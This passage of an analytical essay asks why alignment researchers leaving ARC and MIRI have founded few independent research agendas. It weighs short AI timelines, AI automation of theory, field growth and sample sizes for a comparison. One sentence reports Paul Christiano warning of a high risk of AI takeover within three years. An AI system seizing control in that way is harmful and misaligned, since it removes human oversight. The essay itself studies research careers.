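The last column shows how valuable the six-year programme's result would have to be, compared with the one-year project's, for the two to be equally worth starting. Someone who expects superhuman AI in three years could think theory is twice as valuable as experiments and still reasonably choose the experiment.

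Christiano's timelines are short enough for this to matter. In lectures he released with Wiblin in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A month earlier, he had told journalists, including one from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, that he doubted he would be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slowed AI down. He can still justify working at ARC because, if its research fails, that may become clear soon, and its researchers could then do something else.

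AI could also make theoretical research much faster. In August 2026, ARC was looking for someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. If AI shortened the six-year programme to 18 months, its chance of finishing in time would rise from 25 to 71 percent, even if the median time available is three years. But Christiano thinks AI systems may remain poor at conceptual research for some time. Choosing a new problem is conceptual work, so automation would probably help ARC more than it would help someone trying to found an agenda.

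Short timelines can't explain much about ARC's early years. Christiano described the three to six months before his lectures as especially alarming, and an intern who left ARC in 2022 couldn't have known about that period. The argument is stronger for people who leave from 2026 onwards, but they haven't yet had time to start anything that would count as an independent research agenda.

### Comparing ARC with MIRI

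MIRI's researchers faced the same pull, and some of them moved into experimental work. When MIRI let its theorists go in 2024, most of the new empirical and evaluation jobs already existed, but Demski kept working on theory.

The pull could still have been stronger for ARC's researchers because of when they left. Only nine of the 67 active organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* existed by the end of 2017, when MIRI had already spent five years on agent foundations. A theorist who left MIRI then and wanted to stay in AI safety had few places to go, so starting something may have been one of the better options. ARC's known departures from the permanent staff all came in 2025 or later, when the field had many more organisations.

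The theorists' subject may matter too. Another reply to *PSA* blamed a slump in theoretical alignment on the difficulty of connecting it to large language models. This difficulty is a bigger problem for MIRI's theory of idealised agents than for ARC's methods, which are meant to work on neural networks. ARC's theorists therefore had less reason to think their subject was out of date, but their years of trying to explain neural networks also made it easier for them to move into interpretability.

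We could separate the effect of timing from the effect of training by comparing what people who left ARC and MIRI in the same years had founded within, say, three years of leaving. If timing explains the difference, the two groups should have founded about as much as each other. If the people who left MIRI still founded more, its training or choice of recruits would be a better explanation.

We'd also need to know why they left. MIRI let go of people who planned to continue their research, while Matolcsi had lost confidence in his own, so comparing them would tell us more about who still believed in theory than about which institute trained founders better.

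Far too few people have left ARC so far to make this comparison. If MIRI's true rate were 40 percent and ARC's were 10 percent, a standard statistical test would need about 32 leavers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a difference that large. ARC has had at most four leavers from its permanent staff.

A smaller test could use MIRI alone. If the pull of empirical and evaluation work matters, people who left MIRI before 2020 should have been more likely to found an agenda within three years than people who left after 2022. MIRI's focus and hiring changed over that time, so the result wouldn't be conclusive, but the test would compare people from the same institute. It mainly lacks departure dates for researchers such as Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Ryan Carey and Alex Altair, who could probably supply them in a short email.
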